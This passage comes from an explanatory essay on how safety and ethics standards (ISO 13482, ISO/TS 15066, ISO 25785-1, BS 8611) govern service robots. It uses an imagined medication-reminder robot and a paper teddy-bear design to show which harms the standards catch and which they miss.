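# Standards for responsible robotics: can they make machine behaviour ethically acceptable?

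## What does it mean for a machine to behave acceptably, and what has a standard to do with it?

Responsible robotics is the view that the people who design, sell and use robots are responsible for what the robots do, together with the practices that put this view into effect. It concerns autonomous systems, which are machines that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars and service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, in homes, shops or care facilities. Such machines now move, speak and make decisions around people who had no part in designing them. One way to keep their behaviour acceptable is to write standards, which are documents, agreed in a recognised body, that set requirements or guidance. Standards for robots range from limits on how hard a machine may strike a hand to advice on how far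 it may encourage its user to become attached to it.

Suppose an older woman who lives alone has a small wheeled robot that reminds her to take her medicine. It follows a timetable, drives to her, speaks the reminder and logs whether she took the dose. Even if the timetable is correct, a lot could go wrong. The robot could knock her over in the hallway. It could repeat the reminder every few minutes until she takes the pill just to make it stop. It could use affectionate words, and she might come to believe them even though it feels no affection. If she decides to skip a dose, it could tell her daughter without her permission.

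Real products have come close to this. In their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (a computer scientist and a philosopher) describe a demonstration video of a robot that did little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on why taking it is important. A relative watches her via the Internet, and nothing in the video indicates that the woman knows. Later the robot reminds her that her favourite programme is starting. She has guests and tells it to go away. It answers "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off, to the guests' delight.

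The Andersons object to the lecture as paternalistic, to the watching as a breach of privacy, and to the parting line because it leads a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the machine cannot supply. They admit that the first two objections depend on facts the video does not show. If the woman had asked her relative to look in, or if her memory were failing badly, the same behaviour might be acceptable. A robot's behaviour can therefore be acceptable in one home and unacceptable in another, which makes it hard to write the rules in advance.

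### Machine ethics, wide and narrow

Machine ethics, the field that studies such behaviour, has never had a very clear scope. In 2007 the Andersons defined its aim broadly, as ensuring that the behaviour of machines "toward human users, and perhaps other machines as well, is ethically acceptable". Müller (2020) quotes this definition in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* and remarks that so broad a notion might include mere product safety.

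In the wide sense, machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave acceptably toward people by any means, including ordinary safe design. In the narrow sense, it is the attempt to build machines that represent moral considerations and use them to choose actions. In the case of the refused dose, a designer working in the wide sense might decide beforehand that the robot never contacts the daughter unless the user has switched that function on. A robot built in the narrow sense would choose at the time of the refusal, by weighing the danger of the missed dose against the user's right to refuse it. The philosopher James Moor's distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agents is much the same.

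The Andersons favour the narrow project because designers cannot foresee everything. A cash machine can do only a few things, so its makers can list them and build in safeguards, but an eldercare robot will meet situations that nobody listed. This is also a fair point against standards, since a committee can only write down what its members have thought of. But the Andersons also hold that it would be unwise to let machines act autonomously where ethicists disagree, and whether to tell a daughter about a skipped pill looks like such a case.

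Müller is uneasy about both the weak and the strong versions of machine ethics, because the weak ones apply "having an ethics" to things nobody would normally describe that way, and the strong ones may not describe any existing machine. In the 2026 revision of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he drops the remark about product safety and equates the thin sense of machine ethics with the "ethics of design", now the more common term. Standards belong almost entirely to the ethics of design, since they instruct designers and don't require the robot to reason about anything.

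### Hazard, harm and risk

Even product safety rests on a value judgement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a guide for people who write safety requirements. The guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society".

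The guide also defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For the reminder robot, the moving base is a hazard and a broken hip is a harm. The likelihood depends on how often the woman and the robot share the hallway, how often the sensors miss her, and whether she can get out of the way in time.

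If, to use invented numbers, the robot passes her ten times a day, fails to detect her once in 10,000 passes, and she steps clear half the time, her household would see a collision about once in five and a half years. Ten thousand such households would see about 1,800 collisions a year and, if one in ten breaks a bone, some 180 fractures. Measurement cannot settle whether that is tolerable in exchange for fewer missed doses. Müller calls something an ethical problem only when we do not readily know the right thing to do. By that test, the acceptable rate of collisions is an ethical problem, but the collision itself is not, because everyone is against it.

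If the risk is too high, ISO/IEC set an order for reducing it. Designers should first change the product, for example by making the robot lighter and slower. They should then add guards and protective devices, such as a bumper that cuts the motor, and use warnings in the manual last. This order reflects the fact that guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. Designers must also plan for misuse that they can reasonably foresee. The woman will sooner or later lean on the robot as if it were a walking frame, and a warning in the manual does not excuse a design that lets the robot roll away when she does.

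This vocabulary covers the rest of the list less well. A fall is plainly harm, but nagging and feigned affection count as harm only if they damage the woman's health, and a report to her daughter does not obviously count. BS 8611, a 2016 British standard, extends the same terms to cover ethical harm.

### What a standard is and how a committee makes one

HZN, Croatia's national standards body, defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It must be "for common and repeated use", which rules out a company's private instructions for a single job. Because the definition includes guidelines, a robotics standard may consist entirely of advice and contain nothing that a tester could pass or fail. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* classes standards as "normative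 documents", along with technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations.

The procedure at ISO, whose members are national standards bodies, illustrates what consensus means in practice. Say that one country wants a standard for reminder robots. According to ISO, the proposal goes first to the national bodies on the relevant technical committee. A simple majority of the active members must approve it, and at least five must back it and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who act independently and do not represent their countries, then writes a draft. When they are satisfied with it, they send it to the committee, where national members comment and the text goes through as many versions as they need to reach agreement.

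Every full ISO member then has three months to vote, while the national bodies collect comments in their own countries. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In a committee with 30 participating members, all voting, 20 must approve. If 44 countries vote in total, 12 votes against are enough to defeat the draft and return it to the committee. A draft that passes goes to a final yes-or-no vote on the same terms, and then to publication.

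Standards bodies change their procedures from time to time. ISO and IEC now follow their first common set (ISO/IEC, 2026), and the final vote takes six weeks instead of two months, according to the Japanese standards organisations (JISC/JSA, 2026). The AI Standards Hub lists ISO and the British Standards Institution among the bodies that open drafts to public comment, while others show them only to members or a selected group.

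This process works well for bumpers, because experts can test whether a bumper stops a motor and countries have little reason to disagree about the result. National bodies may disagree, however, about whether a robot may tell a lonely person that it missed her. Since a quarter of the votes can block a text, the wording will probably drift toward something few object to. The resulting standard records what many parties could accept, which does not establish what is right or wrong.

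People often confuse standards with principles, laws and certificates. A principle, such as "robots should not deceive vulnerable people", states an aim but not how to achieve it. A useful standard on the same subject has to tell designers what to do, for example to test the robot's phrases on older users and then ask them what they believe the robot feels. A law comes from a public authority and binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A certificate is a statement by some body that a particular product, process or organisation it examined meets a given standard. A reminder robot may therefore follow a standard without having a certificate, or have a certificate for electrical safety that doesn't cover how it talks.

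Most standards are voluntary. For example, Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, note that makers of networked products are not obliged to adopt the IEEE 802.11 Wi-Fi standard, but that ignoring it would be commercially foolish. Some standards, mostly on safety, become effectively mandatory when a regulator requires proof of compliance before licensing a system, or when a government requires compliance in its purchasing contracts.

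### From laws for robots to rules for people

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In 1942 the writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

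If the reminder robot followed Asimov's laws, they would conflict when the woman refused her pill and ordered the robot out of the kitchen. The Second Law would require it to leave. But the First Law, which takes priority, forbids harm through inaction, so the robot would have to stay and, presumably, press the pill on her. Asimov based many plots on conflicts of this kind.

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems researcher David Woods answered with three "laws of responsible robotics". People may not deploy a robot unless the humans and machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles, so the woman, her nurse and a stranger at the door would get different answers if they asked whether she had taken her pills. And a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it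 can smoothly hand over control to others. The last two laws are worded as duties of the robot, but a robot can tell a nurse from a stranger only if somebody has built it to, and Murphy and Woods place responsibility for its successes and failures with the people around it.

A British group went further the next year. In September 2010 two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, convened people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group's text went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published it in a journal. They grant that Asimov's laws are a handy starting point and then list what is wrong with them. A robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm. Even people misunderstand orders. Above all, the laws address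 the wrong party, because in real life the humans who design and use robots must be the subjects of any law. Their own five principles, in paraphrase, are these:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
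3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary addresses most of the reminder robot's faults. Boden and colleagues write that a robot that watches a vulnerable person round the clock and sends data to a hospital may do some good, but designers must balance this benefit against her privacy and her control over her own life, including refusing treatment. They also worry that a company could let a user grow attached to a robot and then claim that the robot has needs the family must pay for. They allow robots to appear intelligent, but want the user to be able to "lift the curtain" and learn what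 the machine really is. The group found this principle the hardest of the five to phrase. For the fifth, they suggest a public register like the one that records the keeper of every car in the United Kingdom.

The group held that one or more human beings are responsible if a robot's actions break the law, even if the robot has adapted or a user has made it do something its designers never foresaw. The group thus anticipated the possible objection that "tool" is the wrong word for a machine that learns. The Andersons' point about unforeseen situations shows that the responsible people have a difficult job, but it does not refute the group's position.

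Once the rules address people, standards are an established way of telling them what to do, since a toy maker, unlike a robot, can consult a safety document. Boden and colleagues make this connection under their third principle. Household appliances and children's toys are already subject to safety marks, British and international standards, and methods for testing software, and the group wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop the same as soon as possible. It expected this to give the public some assurance before a robot reached the market and to show companies exactly what they had to do.

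The principles alone do not give companies that. No one can check whether an instruction to "balance" has been followed, and a designer who reads all five principles still does not know how many reminders an hour are too many. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI by December 2017, including Asimov's and seven from that year, but found little evidence of good practice to go with them. Winfield's *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (2019) put the number at 25 or more.

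Winfield thinks every standard embodies some principle, usually without stating it. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, rests on the principle that products should do no harm. He calls a standard explicitly ethical if it addresses clearly stated ethical concerns, and he asks only that such a standard remove the potential for unethical effects if possible, reduce it if not, and at the very least bring it to the designer's notice. He and Jirotka describe a path from ethics to standards and from standards to regulation, which they admit is a simplification. The five British principles moved from ethics to standards in 2016, when the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611.

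## Is a physically safe robot already an acceptable one?

Standards for the physical safety of machines are much older than standards on robot ethics, and the maker of a reminder robot has to deal with them first. The most general, ISO 12100, describes a method of risk assessment for all machines. More specific standards cover single features that many machines share, such as emergency stops, and the most specific each cover one type of machine. ISO 13482, for example, covers personal care robots. Where it differs from the general standards, it takes precedence, according to the draft of its second edition (ISO, 2024).

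### From intended use to remaining risk

Under ISO 12100, the maker first writes down what the machine is for, who will use it and where, and how people are likely to misuse it. The reminder robot is meant to be used on indoor floors by one untrained woman in her eighties. But visiting grandchildren may try to ride it, and she may hang her shopping on it.

This first step also determines which standards apply. ISO (2019) compares a "mobile servant robot" to a butler or a secretary in its guidance on ISO 13482, because the robot brings people objects or information. A medical robot diagnoses, treats or monitors a patient. A robot that serves drinks and also dispenses medication to a patient belongs to both categories, so its maker should also consider the standards for medical devices. The reminder robot dispenses nothing, but logging missed doses comes close to monitoring a patient. When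 a robot could belong to more than one type, the manufacturer chooses the type and the intended use. ISO notes that makers usually prefer a single category because they then have to meet only one set of requirements.

The maker next lists the hazards at each stage of the robot's life, from unpacking to disposal, estimates the risk of each and decides which risks are tolerable. The maker reduces the others in the order that the ISO/IEC guide sets, with design first, safeguards second and warnings last. If the robot weighs 20 kg, slowing it from 0.8 to 0.4 metres per second cuts the energy of a collision from 6.4 joules to 1.6. A bumper that stops the motor can reduce the harm from some of the remaining collisions, and the maker can warn about loose rugs in the manual. The maker then repeats the assessment, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, a slower robot blocks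 a narrow hallway for longer, and the woman may try to step over it.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

Many safeguards depend on electronics, which can fail. Engineers call a function such as "detect a person ahead and stop" a safety function, and they derive its required reliability from the risk it must control. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems, they consider how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether people could avoid it. These factors determine which of five performance levels the function needs, from a (the lowest) to e. The draft second edition of ISO 13482 uses a similar method, based on severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, and expresses the result either as a performance level or on a similar scale of "safety integrity levels".

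A broken hip counts as a serious injury, and the woman meets the reminder robot many times a day, but she can usually step aside because it is slow. Under ISO 13849-1, this combination requires performance level d, meaning the safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. If she could not step aside, the standard would require level e, which is ten times stricter.

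The standard would allow up to one failure that could leave somebody unprotected per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous use for one household robot. Ten thousand such robots, switched on all year, run for 87.6 million hours, so the standard would allow up to 87 of these failures a year. Most would injure nobody, since the robot would have to be heading for a person at the time.

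The performance level covers only equipment that breaks. If the woman is lying on the floor after a fall, a working laser scanner may send its beam over her, and the robot will keep driving. The designer chose a sensor that could not detect her, and only a good list of hazards would have revealed this.

### How fast a robot may touch a person

Industrial standards go furthest in quantifying physical contact between robots and people. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people. It limits the force and pressure that an arm may apply to each part of the body. ISO has since merged it into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, whose 2025 version was the first major revision since 2011, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*.

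A designer needs to turn a force limit into a speed, and the specification does this with a simple model. The struck body part is a spring of stiffness k attached to a mass m_H. The robot is a mass m_R that approaches it at speed v. Since both can move after the impact, the mass that matters is the "reduced mass":

μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The energy of their relative motion is ½μv². In the worst case all of it goes into compressing the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

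v = F/√(μk)

For both the hand and the chest, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force to 140 newtons when the robot presses steadily or traps the body part, and to 280 newtons in a brief blow from which the body part can recoil. It puts the mass of a hand at 0.6 kg and its stiffness at 75,000 newtons per metre. With a 10 kg robot, μ is 0.566 kg, √(μk) is about 206, and the highest speed is 280/206, or 1.36 metres per second. The chest has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so for the same robot μ is 8 kg, √(μk) is about 447, and the highest speed is 0.63 metres per second.

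| Body part | Mass | Stiffness | Force limit, brief blow | Top speed, 10 kg robot | Top speed, 100 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

A robot must approach the chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, even though the chest is softer and has the same force limit. A free hand is light, so the blow knocks it away, while the torso stays in place and absorbs the energy. For the same reason, the robot's weight makes little difference when it hits a hand but a good deal when it hits the chest, so making a robot lighter mainly protects people against blows to the torso.

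The specification also limits pressure, because a sharp edge concentrates a modest force on a small area. The pressure limits are based on the onset of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 cm square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until it began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile of these pain thresholds, so roughly three-quarters of them were lower, and a contact within the limits may still hurt. The force limits used above are based instead on a review of 188 earlier sources on minor injuries such as bruises.

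Neither basis fits the woman in the hallway well. In Raconteur's *What happens when your robots go haywire*, a spokesperson for the British Standards Institution (BSI) asks whether evidence from fit, healthy volunteers of working age is valid for robots in public places. The same doubt applies to an older person's home. The calculation also ignores balance, although the main danger to her is a fall. A push at the hip well below 280 newtons would not bruise a factory worker but could knock her over.

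### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482 gives no such table of limits. ISO (2014) admitted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed when it published the standard. It thought later editions might contain fuller figures for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women. In the meantime, manufacturers may use figures from other sources, but must show that they are appropriate. A working group of ISO's robotics committee now deals with biomechanical data for contact between people and robots.

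The standard requires the full risk assessment of ISO 12100, with additions for robots that move among people without a fence. The manufacturer has to consider people with different knowledge, experience and physical condition, unexpected floor surfaces, and people or pets that jump into the robot's path. After taking all the protective measures, the manufacturer has to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO says this depends on "the application and the intended use", so the manufacturer still makes the value judgement.

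The standard defines zones around the robot to keep it from hitting anyone. When the sensors detect a person in the "safeguarded space", the robot must respond, for instance by changing course, slowing down or limiting its force. If the person enters the "protective stop space", it must halt. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes for half a second. It covers about 28 cm before stopping. If the woman walks toward it at one metre per second, she covers another 80 cm, so the stop zone has to reach a little over a metre ahead.

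But the robot has to come close to her to be heard, and she has to be able to pass it in the hallway. A robot that froze whenever she came within a metre would be safe but nearly useless. The ISO guidance therefore allows safe states other than stopping. The robot may instead adjust its speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is in front of it. Under the guidance, makers should also limit the force of intended contact, such as handing over a glass, so that it causes no pain or discomfort. They should prevent unintended contact, above all collisions and trapping.

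The standard goes beyond ordinary machine safety by requiring makers, when they list hazards, to pay particular attention to the uncertainty of the robot's autonomous decisions and to what could follow from a wrong one. The reminder robot, for example, might announce a dose that the woman has already taken. If she trusts the robot more than her memory, she takes it twice. The maker can make the decision more reliable, for instance with a pillbox that registers when she opens it, or limit the harm from a mistake by having the robot ask whether she has taken the pill instead of telling her to take it. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, that includes tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions.

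For the purposes of the standard, ISO assumes in its guidance that the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, including such mistakes. Neither the robot nor a user who operates it as intended carries this responsibility. This agrees with the British principle that humans are the responsible agents. ISO bases its assumption on the state of the technology in 2019, when personal care robots had little autonomy and usually made only simple decisions. It does not argue that the same must hold for more capable machines.

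### The second edition

The second edition will widen the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones. The 2024 draft adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, expands the treatment of wearable robots, and removes the clauses on robots that carry people. The 2014 edition also covered pets and property where appropriate, but the new scope mentions only human safety. The draft also contains a clause on mental stress and one on autonomous decisions and actions, which guides the maker on safe design, safeguards, information for users and testing.

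Revision has been slow. National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remains current.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

For most machines, the simple last resort is to cut the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor stops moving, and the reminder robot, on a low base with wheels, rolls to a halt. Engineers call the immediate removal of power a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power, and a category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

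A robot that walks on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power to its motors makes it fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The article comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject, but basic mechanics supports it. If the robot falls like a stiff, uniform rod tipping over about its feet, its top moves at √(3gL(1 − cos θ)), where g is the acceleration of gravity, L the height and θ the angle from vertical. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that gives 3.8 metres per second at 45 degrees and 7.1 at the floor. A real robot would fold at the joints and fall less hard, but these speeds are far above the 0.33 metres per second calculated for a 100 kg robot and a human chest.

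A study group on humanoid robots at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that stand in one place or stay upright without active balancing. The proposal for a new ISO standard, published by BSI, lists the gaps in industry: the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover factories.

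The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, addresses the problem by defining a robot with "actively controlled stability" as one that needs active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. The maker of such a robot therefore has to assess loss of power as a possible source of harm and cannot assume that it makes the robot safe. The definition covers two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. A separate second part will deal with how companies install and use them.

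A balancing robot can still reach a safe state, but it has to move to get there. ISO 13482 allows for this because it defines a safe state as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard, without mentioning power. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes one such robot, Digit 5, which Agility Robotics presented in September 2026. The humanoid watches for people and then steers around them, stops or sits down. Sitting gives it a much shorter distance to fall. But this approach only works if the motors, sensors and balancing software all work during the emergency, while a category 0 stop needs almost nothing to work. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, had complained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that humanoids lacked even a basic emergency stop with a big red button.

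ISO 25785-1 will not help the woman at home, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, so the national bodies still have to hold their main vote on it. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that a parallel European project began in January 2026.

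The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

### Gaps that reviewers have found

The most direct criticism of ISO 13482 concerns public spaces. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, because it assumes that public spaces present the same hazards as homes and offices. They name three differences: crowds, social norms (including how much distance people expect others to keep), and misbehaviour.

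The reminder robot may face new problems if it leaves the flat for the lobby of her building. If the lobby is crowded, a robot that stops for one person may trip the person behind. A neighbour who doesn't know the machine may expect it to give way, as another person would. Teenagers may block its path to see what it does.

The criticism holds, although the standard does instruct makers to consider exposed persons other than the user, sudden movements by people and foreseeable misuse. A conscientious maker could identify all three of the hazards above from those instructions. But another maker could overlook them and still claim to have followed the procedure, so specific requirements would help. Salvini and colleagues analyse the text of the standard and do not count accidents that the gap has caused.

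Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, makes a similar objection to the second edition. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that the revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but sets no limits, tests or means of enforcement for the complexities of collaboration between people and robots. This would be too harsh as a criticism of the whole document, since the 2024 draft asks for verification of most hazards and includes an example of how to measure braking distance. The objection is fairer when applied to the effects of living with a robot for months, because it is harder to test whether owners have come to trust a robot too much than to measure how far it travels before it stops.

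Prather, who works for the standards body ASTM, makes the same complaint about humanoids in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. Prather lists emotional influence and untrained users, along with dynamic stability, among the risks that current standards overlook. Researchers have done little to fill the gap. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions.

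### The reminder robot after a safety assessment

A maker who follows ISO 13482 carefully will have dealt reasonably well with the danger that the robot knocks its user over. The robot will be light and slow, its sensors will have a known reliability, and the maker will have considered household hazards such as rugs, cats and grandchildren. Since nobody has good figures on how hard a robot can safely bump into a frail person, the maker should keep contact forces well below the industrial limits.

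Physical safety covers only some of the harm the repeated reminders can do. A reminder that leads to a double dose is a safety hazard. Reminders that distress her might come under the draft's clause on mental stress, but reminders that merely wear her down until she gives in would probably pass.

It offers even less guidance on the message to her daughter and none on the affectionate words. The new clauses on data protection should make it harder for a stranger to read the medication log, but they don't settle whether the daughter should have her own login. That depends on what her mother wants. The affectionate words raise an ethical issue, and BSI's consumer brochure *Personal care robots* states that ISO 13482 does not cover such issues.

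A safety assessment could even make the robot less acceptable in one respect. A missed dose can put the woman in hospital, so a maker who counts only bodily harm has a reason to make the reminders more insistent and to alert the daughter automatically. That maker would give no weight to the woman's right to refuse the pill, because overriding it injures nobody. The maker needs a wider definition of harm, such as the one in BS 8611, to take that right into account.

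## How does a designer find the ethical problems of a robot before it is sold?

BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016 and revised it in 2023. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) gives the 2016 definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm occurs, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard.

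By this definition, the reminder robot harms the woman if its repeated reminders make her miserable, even if her health does not suffer. It is less clear whether the report to her daughter harms her. If she finds out and stops trusting the robot or her daughter, her well-being has suffered. If she never finds out, her well-being may be unaffected, although many people would say that the robot's maker had wronged her. BS 8611 avoids this problem by listing breaches of privacy as a separate hazard, so a designer who works through the list will consider the report whether or not it affects her well-being.

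BS 8611 starts from possible harms. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from IEEE, starts from what people value and works towards a design.

### Working from a list of harms

Ethical risk assessment, the procedure in BS 8611, has the same steps as a safety assessment under ISO 12100, from listing the hazards to reducing the risks. Winfield and Winkle say that research ethics committees have long done essentially the same for experiments.

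Winfield counts 20 hazards in the 2016 edition, grouped as societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, breaches of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. Loss of employment can affect people who never meet the robot, such as a care worker whose visits it replaces. The current edition also appears to cover loss of human autonomy, lack of informed consent and dehumanisation, because *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) matches its own findings to entries on these hazards. Over-reliance, such as mistaking an exercise robot for a medical authority, comes under inappropriate trust.

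A trade-press article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), describes the four-page table of hazards, which lists for each one the risk, a measure to reduce it, a comment and a way to check the measure. One hazard is that a robot trusts a human inappropriately, which could lead to malign or inadequate control. The suggested measure is to build in a model of appropriate human control. According to the comment, the robot should be able to reach a safe state whatever else it is doing. The checks are software verification and expert guidance. For the reminder robot, the human might be a visitor who is annoyed by the reminders and tells it to stop them for good.

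As in machine safety, designers should first aim for "inherently ethical design" and add safeguards where that is not practicable, until the ethical risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this phrase means that a company may stop reducing a risk only when reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Designers should also allow for users who cannot read a manual or hear an alarm. Perceived harm counts too, because it causes fear and stress, so a robot that always looks as if it might hit a user needs redesigning even if it never would.

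Robots that learn need extra care, because two identical machines can come to behave differently. One reminder robot might learn that its owner gives in after the fourth reminder, while another learns that one is enough. Under BS 8611, designers and operators should be able to identify such changes in each robot.

The standard suggests six methods for checking the result: validation with users, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment, and compliance tests. Some are more conclusive than others. A tester can establish that no message leaves the robot when the reporting function is off. Whether the robot treats its user with respect is harder to establish, and the committee behind the standard accepted that validation could well produce different outcomes with different users and that designers may struggle to obtain a precise ethical specification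 to test against.

The 2023 revision updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the advice on verification and validation. According to BSI (2023), the changes are meant to help users identify ethical risks better. The guide covers the robot's whole life cycle, and BSI intends it for managers, operators and systems integrators as well as designers.

BS 8611 is guidance. According to the foreword to the 2016 edition, it should not be quoted as a specification or a code of practice, and nobody can claim to comply with it. A manufacturer therefore cannot cite it on the packaging as proof that a robot is ethical, and a laboratory cannot fail a robot against it. This gives buyers little assurance, but it also allowed the committee to include hazards such as deception, for which there is no agreed pass mark.

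### An imagined teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the procedure on RoboTed, a smart teddy bear that exists only on paper. The bear recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories and sings. It can also act as a child minder, because parents can watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. It has cameras for eyes, shuffles and crawls on motorised limbs, and relies on a chatbot in the cloud for conversation. The two researchers listed 13 hazards and rated the likelihood of each as high, medium or low. Nine of them give a good idea of the range:

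| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone trips over the crawling bear | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
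| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell when her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voice |
| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear as a child minder | High | Remove the child-minder function |
| Weak security | Hackers gain access to sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Loss of privacy | Someone steals images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way that auditors can check |
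| Lack of transparency | Nobody can work out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |
| Unrepairability | A single fault ends the bear's life | Medium | Use replaceable parts, especially the battery |

The assessment led Winfield and Winkle to recommend dropping one of the bear's five functions, because they thought no safeguard would stop parents from relying on it too heavily. The assessment also led to a new function, the bear's need for sleep.

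That new function is questionable. It would limit playing time, but it would also teach the child that the bear has needs, which is the kind of belief the measure against deception is meant to prevent. Boden and colleagues had worried about companies that tell families a robot has needs. A plain timer that a parent explains would avoid the problem. The example of the sleeping bear suggests that designers should repeat an ethical risk assessment after each new measure, as they do in machine safety.

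Five of the 13 hazards, including weak security and the missing data log, were not in the 2016 edition of BS 8611, so a designer who used only its list would have missed them. Winfield and Winkle regard the list as a starting point and describe the assessment as subjective and dependent on a team that can imagine what might go wrong. There are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, and the risk may differ between cultures, so they advise designers to involve a wide range of potential users and have psychologists or social scientists interpret the answers. The exercise shows that the procedure can change a design, but because nobody built the bear, it doesn't show whether a child would be better off with the changed one.

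### Guidewords for finding what the list misses

If finding ethical problems depends on imagination, prompting it systematically should help. Safety engineers have long done this with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies short guidewords to each part of a system and asks what would happen if it deviated from the plan. Menon and colleagues adapted the method to ethics as EHAZOP, which considers deviations from what the user expects. The team applies seven guidewords (MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER) to the robot's functions and to characteristics such as its size and degree of autonomy.

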